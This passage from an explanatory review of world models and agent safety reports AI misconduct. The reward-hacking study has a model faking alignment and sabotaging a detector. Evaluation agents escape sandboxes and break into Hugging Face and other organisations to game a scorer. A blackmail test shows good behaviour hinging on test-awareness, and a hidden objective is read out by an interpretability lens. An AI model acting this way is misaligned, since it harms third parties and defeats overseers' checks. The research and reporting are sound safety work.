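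A goal that belongs to no character could be simple. In one of their hypothetical examples, developers train a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a liar, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. That character really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, and the usual character is never asked about them. Someone who examined each character for dishonesty would then find none, although the system as a whole deceives its users.

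An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that post-training affects more than the text a model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in the user's voice that offered a dice calculation if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it, giving "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, which varied the tasks and which side of the coin led to each, the model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to its preferred task. The pre-trained model, before post-training, mostly gave each side about 50 per cent.

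The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes. Either way, the result matters for combined systems because predicting a coin toss is a job for a world model, and training for good behaviour biased that prediction towards a preferred outcome. Dreamer 4 has a barrier that keeps information about the task out of its predictions, but an ordinary language model does not.

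### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when a model learns to cheat in realistic training. They gave a pre-trained model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending a test run early so that it appears to have passed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew were open to these tricks.

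The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour worsened on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. Half of its responses to questions about its goals included private reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. When asked to help write code for research on detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector 12 per cent of the time. Nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary safety training with human feedback improved its behaviour in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

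One of the team's remedies, called *inoculation prompting*, was to change the instructions during training. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The method works much like the request for insecure code in Betley and colleagues' control experiment. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

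Each side of the dispute can explain part of this. The reward explains why the model cheated and kept cheating under the new instructions, but not why it attempted sabotage, which was never rewarded in training. The character theory explains the sabotage and why a change of wording prevented most of it. The reward probably determines which behaviour training strengthens, and what the network learned in pre-training probably determines which other behaviours appear with it. The experiment used tasks selected for their flaws and a model taught about cheating in advance, so its rates are not estimates for released models.

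### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, something similar happened by accident and on a much larger scale while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report confirms that they gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

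METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible by the intended route, and agents given these tasks began looking for a general way to fool the scorer. METR analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while another 30 or so were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records.

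The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their records to see whether they had obtained the answers legitimately. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. They were already cheating because the reward was badly specified, and this mistake led them to attack another company to find out how to cheat better.

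Much of the agents' behaviour in this incident doesn't fit the theory that reinforcement learning produces agents that care only about their score. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the result. Many wrote excitedly about finding "peers". An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this, though some that volunteered for these experiments believed they had already lost their chance of passing. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which could also explain the behaviour. The incident is better evidence that agents will go far beyond what their developers intended in pursuit of a score than it is for either theory of where their goals come from.

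METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices and too much material to read itself, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that this model made errors and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, so the exact counts may be inaccurate.

### Did the agents mistake real targets for simulated ones?

In the Hugging Face case, METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the test, and found strong evidence that agents often recognised it as out of bounds. One agent reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part. METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

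The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) are less clear. The test prompt told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the real internet, where they broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic concluded at the time that the models had believed these systems were part of the exercise.

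Anthropic has since withdrawn the strongest version of that claim. In a later assessment, it attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it has studied less closely.

| Model | What it concluded about its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
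| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed |
| Internal research model | A replica of the entire internet, until it changed its mind | Stopped once it recognised that the target was real |

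Mythos 5's case worried Anthropic most. Investigators reran the model from points in the original record, with clearer evidence that the environment was real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. The internal model's restraint may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

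Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the original run, without the task or the earlier steps. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the result came from a real system. Some of that difference is reasonable, since the model in the original run had been told that there was no internet access. But the comparison suggests that the network could judge the evidence better when it had no task to finish. As with the coin, choosing actions seems to have interfered with predicting the world.

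In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is therefore hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

In reply, Yann LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed computing environments meant to stop anything inside from affecting the outside world. He has a point, and Anthropic likewise believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But Anthropic's sandboxes had been left open by mistake, while the agents at OpenAI found and exploited a flaw that nobody had known about. A sandbox has to be much more secure if the agents inside search it for weaknesses. Leaky sandboxes also do not explain why the agents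 went on once they were outside, and a planner of the kind LeCun proposes could do the same if breaking out lowered its predicted cost.

### What does training inside a simulated environment add?

When a language model also simulates the agent's environment, the predictor and the policy can be separate networks again, and each can have its own faults. *Qwen-AgentWorld* shows why developers want such a simulator. The skills its agents learned in simulation carried over to real web searches, so the agents had learned more than how to exploit the simulator.

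An agent can improve on average and still learn bad habits. A simulator made from a language model returns whatever text seems likely to follow the agent's command. If a confidently worded command makes a report of success more likely, reinforcement learning will favour confident wording, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned movements that stopped simulated monsters from firing. Such tricks would probably appear mainly where the simulator lacks a detailed description of the starting state. There is little direct evidence that language-model agents have learned them. A good test would compare an agent's success in the simulator with its success on identical tasks in the real program as training continues.

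There is better evidence that agents learn the flaws of ordinary software environments. OpenAI's report traces the communication behind the Hugging Face attack to training runs in May 2026. One task depended on a file that the agent couldn't reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Others found the notes and began leaving their own. The research agents that set up a new message board in July had trained while the earlier one existed. OpenAI had deleted the old messages by then, but the agents retained what they had learned in training. The timing makes it plausible, but does not prove, that training taught them to look for each other.

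Training in simulations might also teach an agent that nothing it does is real. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 environments it meets are simulated, and that it then sees clues 100 times more likely to occur in the real world than in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1, so the agent should still be 91 per cent confident that it is in one. Even so, a 9 per cent chance that it is attacking a real company should be more than enough to make it stop.

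Anthropic looked in Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Some records from reinforcement learning contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, so the environments probably did not reward it directly. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour made biased reasoning rarer on a test Anthropic kept out of training.

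## Why might builders not foresee what the combined system will do?

OpenAI meant its agents to work alone, and Anthropic meant its agents to have no internet access. Ordinary mistakes in the set-up partly explain what followed. But joining a world model to an optimiser also creates behaviour that careful builders may not foresee, even when they have tested each part and found nothing wrong.

### Accurate predictions and bad control

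Builders usually judge a world model by its average accuracy on recorded data, but a planner relies on some parts of the model more than others. Wang and colleagues point out that the planner's search determines which parts of the learned dynamics matter most.

Suppose the warehouse model is right about 99.9 per cent of recorded moves, and all its mistakes concern a ramp that appears in the other 0.1 per cent. It predicts that a loaded robot will climb the ramp, but the robot will tip over. If the ramp looks like the shortest way to the bay, the planner will choose it on every trip, and every trip will fail. A model that was right only 90 per cent of the time would do better if its mistakes all concerned aisles the robot never used.

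*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. Objective mismatch arises because the model is trained to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, without using reward, while the planner looks for the highest reward. Control engineers have long fitted a model before using it, but they assume plentiful data from the whole range of states and actions, whereas a learning agent's data cluster around the routes to its goal.

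Lambert and colleagues measured the mismatch on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to test data with the reward a planner earned by using it, averaged over ten trials. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when the test data came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when the data represented the full range of states.

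In one experiment, researchers looked for a model that predicted well but controlled badly. They started with a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly, so a developer choosing by likelihood would have picked the altered model. This was a deliberate attack, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. But in ordinary training on the same task, the reward also peaked at a very different time from when prediction error was lowest.

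Later work supports the finding. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model's predictive accuracy is often not correlated with the quality of the actions chosen using it. The faulty model in the Wall task, whose error on held-out data looked normal, is a recent example.

One remedy is to make the model most accurate near the best route. Lambert and colleagues found that this helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best route in advance, and performance fell when the data stayed too close to it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead trained the model and the policy on a single objective. A classifier is trained to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones, the model learns to produce realistic transitions, and the policy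 learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. The method matched earlier ones and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard. The drawback is that builders would probably learn little from testing the model or the policy alone.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the two objectives as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable", and the mismatch between them as often acceptable for a single task but critical when the environment changes. A robot that has worked well for a year may therefore start to fail when somebody moves the shelves.

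### What the latent state leaves out

A latent state is sufficient for a task if it keeps everything needed to predict the reward. It is sufficient for safety if it keeps everything needed to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues distinguish these because two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a way that matters for safety.

Suppose a canopy hides one aisle of the warehouse from the ceiling camera. A worker walks under it and either comes out at the far end or stays there. The latest photograph is the same in both cases. Taking the crate down the aisle also earns 3 points in both cases, because the objective only counts tiles and the crate arrives even if the robot hits somebody on the way. Keeping track of the worker therefore doesn't improve reward predictions, so a model trained only to predict reward may represent both cases with the same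 latent state.

| | Worker has left | Worker is still there |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for using the aisle | 3 | 3 |
| True chance of hitting her | 0 | 20 per cent |
| Best estimate from the shared latent state | 0.4 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

If she is still there in one such history out of 50, as in the last row, the average risk is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 per cent. A guardrail that blocks any plan with a risk above 1 per cent will let the robot through in both cases. Rewriting the guardrail won't help much, because no component that reads only this latent state can tell the two cases apart. Tests of the reward predictions will find no error, and even the 0.4 per cent is correct on average.

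The example shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. According to Wang and colleagues, the risk applies particularly to models like MuZero's, which keep only what planning for a task requires. Training the model to predict later photographs would help here, since the worker will eventually walk out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends reconstructing images to trace what a compressed state has lost, but reconstructing the present photograph would reveal nothing here because the worker isn't in it. The same article warns that rare faults and safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data, in which case the model has no examples to teach it what to remember.

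### A world model that nobody designed

Builders may also have a world model in their system without knowing it, because a policy may learn one during training. Many developers train policies directly on rewards or demonstrations and never build a model of the environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended working without such a model in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the approach doesn't avoid world models altogether. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can reconstruct a predictive model of its environment from its choices alone.

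The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states don't change over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ if, for every goal of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

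To reconstruct the world model, an experimenter offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot that drives onto a wet tile gets across 70 per cent of the time. Its goal is to sound the horn or flash the lamp, then try the tile ten times. If it sounds the horn, it must get across at most k times, and if it flashes the lamp, it must get across more than k times. With k = 6, the lamp is the better bet, because the robot has a 65 per cent chance of crossing more than six times. With k = 7, the horn is better, at 62 per cent. If the robot switches from lamp to horn at that point, its choices fit a probability of about 0.7. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

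If p is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The guarantee is therefore much weaker for rare events, relative to how likely they are. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the formula gives these limits:

| True probability of the event | Largest possible error | Error as a multiple of the probability |
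|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 4.7 |

An agent can meet this standard of competence and still have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn such rare transitions. They also prove that an agent that optimises only for the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model.

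Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent trained on many simple tasks has to learn a model of its environment, and that it could then use this model for tasks nobody trained it for. If so, builders can't reliably predict what the agent can do from a list of its training tasks.

### How far does the theorem reach?

Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model. As they acknowledge, they did not prove that the agent uses this information to plan, which is the most important limit of their result. Experiments on networks' internals are needed to find out whether they do plan.

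Real agents also tend to be good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an imperfect agent whose choices follow fixed rules based on its current state and goal cannot keep its failure rate within a single limit for goals of every length. It will always fail at some sufficiently long goal. The original theorem still holds for goals up to a fixed length, but few agents are likely to satisfy its assumption for long goals. Lu and colleagues think an agent knows some parts of its environment better than others, and that success often depends on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website or submitting a checkout form.

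One procedure certifies an agent's knowledge of a single transition at a time. It gives tighter limits when the failure rate is low, but it takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it is of little use for discovering probabilities that nobody has measured.

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents that broke the assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The reconstructed models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

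*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot observe everything. In this extension, the goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that someone tells the agent which task it faces, and examines what the agent's memory must then contain.

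This means that builders can't rule out a good world model in an agent just because they didn't include one in the design, though it doesn't establish that any particular commercial agent has one.

### Parts that fail together

Engineers often add a second component to catch the mistakes of the first. Suppose a policy overlooks a worker in 1 per cent of scenes, and so does the world model that checks its plans. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook her in one scene out of 10,000. If both rely on the same faulty image encoder, they may overlook her in the same scenes, which would be one in 100. Testing each part separately gives an error rate of 1 per cent in either case, so it doesn't show how often both will fail together.

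Wang and colleagues call this *common-mode failure* and attribute it to shared representations and shared data. Sharing appeals to companies because it lets them reuse expensive training. The video company Runway, for example, builds its video, interface and robot models on one backbone, then trains each further for its own purpose. Its co-chief executive Germanidis presents this as a strength in the sponsored essay *Runway*. It may well help performance, but it could also make one of these models a poor check on another.

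Retraining makes the combined behaviour even harder to predict. After an update to the warehouse model, the planner may choose different routes even though its code is the same, and data from those routes are then used in the next round of training. Lambert and colleagues observe that this loop becomes harder to analyse as the data change, and they left the effect out of their experiments for simplicity.

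In one experiment, pole-balancing models were trained only on data from an agent's own runs. Their error on the wider range of states soon rose, while their error on familiar data was still slowly falling. An engineer who monitored only the familiar data would have thought the model was improving.

### What outsiders can see

People outside a company might notice what its builders have missed, but they need to know what the company is building. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) takes its title from a TechCrunch report of 18 September. Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas* reports that AMI Labs' co-founder Michael Rabbat said at a conference panel that the company was still doing research and would talk about its projects when it was ready. The head of Physicl, which supplies data to world-model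 companies, said he didn't know what his customers were making with the data.

This secrecy mostly concerns products and timetables. ClawBeat suggests it probably extends to architectures and benchmarks, but gives no evidence. There are clear exceptions, since Runway has released the weights of its robot model Praxis-1 and PAN 2 is open source.

Secrecy about products can still obstruct a safety assessment. Assessors must know a planner's task, its objective and where it will operate to work out which predictions it will rely on. A supplier in Physicl's position cannot check whether its data cover the dangerous situations a customer's robot will meet. Open weights solve only part of this problem, because the same world model may be safe in a video game but dangerous in a forklift.

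### When is a modular design easier to understand?

Many researchers expect a system with a separate world model and an explicit objective to be easier to understand than a policy that maps camera images directly to actions. Wei and colleagues list explainability among the aims of learning an explicit model. Richens and colleagues argue that direct access to an agent's world model helps engineers predict its behaviour where safety is critical.

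Having a separate world model to inspect helps, especially after something has gone wrong. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues could trace the planner's failures to the model's training data. With an end-to-end policy, they would have had no separate predictions to compare with reality. Richens and colleagues hope to extract world models from such policies too, but even their 20-state environment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to recover, and a robot with a camera has far too many states to list.

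A modular design may not let builders predict failures. Lambert and colleagues' pole-balancer had a separate model, a separate planner and a written reward, yet the model's likelihood score was a poor guide to how well the system performed.

The advantage is greatest when the parts are actually separate, with different weights and, as far as possible, different data. For this reason, Wang and colleagues classify systems by how their functions depend on each other rather than by the visible boundaries between modules. It also helps if people can read the state that the objective scores, and if engineers retest the whole system whenever they retrain a part. Having few possible plans helps too. An engineer can read all eight of the warehouse robot's three-step plans before switching it on, but at longer horizons there are too many to read, so the engineer has to run the planner to find out which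 one it will choose.

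## What can interpretability reveal about the model and the plan?

Running a planner shows which plan it chooses, but not why. *Interpretability* research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. For a combined system, engineers want to know what the world model represents, which futures the system compares before it acts, and what objective it uses to rank them. They also need to know whether an explanation is *faithful*, that is, whether it describes the calculation that produces the behaviour rather than a pattern that only accompanies it.

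### Turning rollouts into pictures or words

The simplest way to inspect an imagined future is to turn it into something people can look at. This is easy with DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes one part of the model that reconstructs a picture from the latent state and another that predicts the reward. An engineer can run both at every step of a rollout and see each imagined scene next to its predicted reward.

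Pictures decoded from a model's rollouts can expose its faults. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) gave the older DreamerV2 the first 15 frames of an episode and decoded its rollouts for the next 35. Objects changed shape and colour, a visible sign that the later frames were unreliable. However, Wang and colleagues caution that realism can hide errors about cause and effect, so more realistic pictures are not necessarily more trustworthy.

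Some newer world models don't produce images that people can inspect. V-JEPA 2 and other *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs) predict only latent states. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) says the resulting difficulty of interpreting them is a structural consequence of the design. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes two 2026 variants of Dreamer that also drop image reconstruction. One reason to drop it is that a latent state trained to reconstruct images may preserve irrelevant detail, according to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026).

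Engineers can add a decoder afterwards, as *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) did for a navigation system that predicts future latent states. From a single state predicted 0.4 seconds ahead, the added decoders recovered free space, depth and the layout of objects. They were more accurate than decoders using four standard image encoders' summaries of the real future picture.

*From Foresight to Forethought* (2025) fine-tunes a vision-language model to describe a robot's behaviour from the latent states predicted in rollouts, instead of from images, and uses the descriptions to choose among plans. People can check a sentence about a dropped cup much faster than a list of numbers. But the describing model is also learned, and it may describe a failed grasp as a success.

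### Reading a latent state with a probe

A *probe* is a small model that predicts a known fact from another network's activations. To find out whether the warehouse model keeps track of the worker under the canopy, engineers could record its latent states in several thousand scenes, note where she really was, and fit

estimate = w · z + b,

where z is the latent state, and w and b are the probe's weights. If the estimates are good in new scenes, the latent state contains the information. A linear probe like this is too simple to do much of the work itself.

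Probes became popular partly because of research on the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves from records of games. Their probes recovered the position of the pieces from the network's activations, although its input contained only moves. When they edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Their probes had to be nonlinear, but Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear ones worked if they classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe may therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong categories, even though the network represents the information.

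Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes to two world models of Atari games, using 10,000 frames per game. The scores below are for a world model called IRIS on Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average.

| What the probe estimates | From IRIS's activations | From the raw picture |
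|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Game score | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score reveal little about IRIS, because the same probe works just as well on the raw picture. Only the results for the ball show that the model has extracted information from the picture.

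To test whether IRIS uses this information, Zhang also shifted its activations along the probe's direction (replacing z with z + αw) and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the information, which seems too strong. The test didn't measure whether the predicted ball moved to the right place, and a shift in almost any direction might have a similar effect.

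Better controls can overturn a promising result. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) tested whether a JEPA trained on simulated fluids organises its latent state around physical quantities. The researchers fixed three criteria in advance, and the JEPA failed all of them. Probes also did as well or better on two control networks that had never seen real physics, one trained only on still frames and the other on made-up dynamics. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem with language models that reason in activations instead of text. Patterns that earlier researchers attributed to this kind of reasoning also appeared in models without the mechanism for it, and even in untrained ones.

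### Readable states and wrong predictions

A probe of the present state does not show whether the model can predict the next one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, ran both kinds of test on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching with a jointed arm. They compared a planner called TD-MPC2, a JEPA called LeWM, and DreamerV3. Each model predicted ahead from the start of 1,000 recorded episodes, given the actions taken. The researchers then measured how well the predicted latent states agreed with those the model computed from the real observations.

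Probes could usually read positions accurately, but they read velocities less accurately, especially in models trained on pictures, because a single picture doesn't show how fast something is moving. On the cart and pole, agreement after ten steps was 64 per cent for the picture-trained DreamerV3 and 30 per cent for TD-MPC2, though controllers of both kinds can earn high rewards with rollouts this inaccurate. LeWM reached 97 per cent but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the exact state instead of pictures. Swinging up the pole takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps, so accuracy over ten was not enough.

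In another test, the researchers planned with the true simulator and added noise to its predictions. The reward fell as the noise increased, but the probes still recovered the state perfectly. Engineers who relied on probes alone would have missed the fault.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may succeed because their policy and value networks compensate for bad rollouts. If so, an engineer who decodes a rollout may be looking at a predicted future that had little influence on the agent's action. The tasks were deliberately simple, and the results show that an agent can have good control without an accurate model, but not that every world model has this problem.

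Engineers can also probe for changes in the environment. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) trained probes to estimate these changes from the difference between two successive latent states. In a two-room navigation task, probes of an earlier model, Sub-JEPA, gave estimates whose correlation with the true values was up to 0.997 for the state itself but at most 0.928 for changes. The Delta-JEPA model, whose training emphasises differences between latent states, reached 0.997 for changes too. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) similarly probes every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder. But the encoder only interprets video, and a planner also depends on the part of the model that predicts what comes next.

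### A plan inside a network with no planner

Some networks seem to plan although nobody gave them a planner or a world model. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in a chess network that chooses moves without explicit search. The clearest case is probably in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025).

Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned from 250 million steps of play. Each layer of its network holds 32 numbers for each square of the grid, which made it easier for the researchers to know where to look for information about a particular square.

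Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right or never), so a linear probe needs only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The probes predicted these facts far better from the network's activations than similar probes did from the board itself.

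The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the grid, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

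| Route changed | Success at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

This is strong evidence that the decoded plan guides the agent, because changing the plan made the agent behave in a specific, predicted way over many moves. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

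*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a similar network does this. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, which is part of the kind of world model that Richens and colleagues' theorem leads us to expect. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a planned path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

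### Plans inside a language model

Language models are much larger and have no grid to show where a plan might be. In 2025, Anthropic researchers nevertheless found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picked a rhyme before writing the line that would end with it. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line that ended in a different word.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a more general method, the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the network's final layer, at the same point in the text and later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying a layer's activations h by its J and applying the network's usual output step ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly h tends to make the model produce it, now or later.

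Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

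The method also works on verse. Sonnet 4.5 continued "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight", and swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The model therefore chose "coming" partly because of a word it had not yet written. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

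Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the part of the activations that this lens can read. Only some of a model's calculations use it. In one test, they gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space.

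In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words associated with tests, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model's good behaviour had depended partly on its prediction that the scenario was a test.

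### Could engineers find the objective and change it?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed finding the search process inside a trained network and giving it a new target. The proposal depends on capable networks developing a general search process that can accept different targets, as a satellite navigation system accepts different destinations. If the network has also formed a concept of what its users want, engineers could make that concept the target without defining it themselves.

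Engineers can redirect a model's search towards what users want only if the search is separate enough from its target that they can change the target without breaking the search. They also have to find the model's concept of what users want and check that it represents what they think it does. And other parts of the network, such as a learned habit or a second copy of the old target, must not restore the old behaviour.

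The Sokoban experiments fall well short of this. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, but every successful intervention ended with the boxes on their original targets. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues came closer with a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese and partly redirected the network by changing them. But the network pursued different goals in different contexts, and its representation of the cheese was spread across several parts of it.

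Changing the target is easy in a system with a separate planner. In V-JEPA 2, for example, the operator supplies a different photograph. An agent trained on imagined rollouts is harder to redirect, because editing the reward predictor doesn't change a finished policy until someone retrains it. Engineers still have to choose a good target in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that the lens can help reveal a hidden objective. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readout even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but never appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective.

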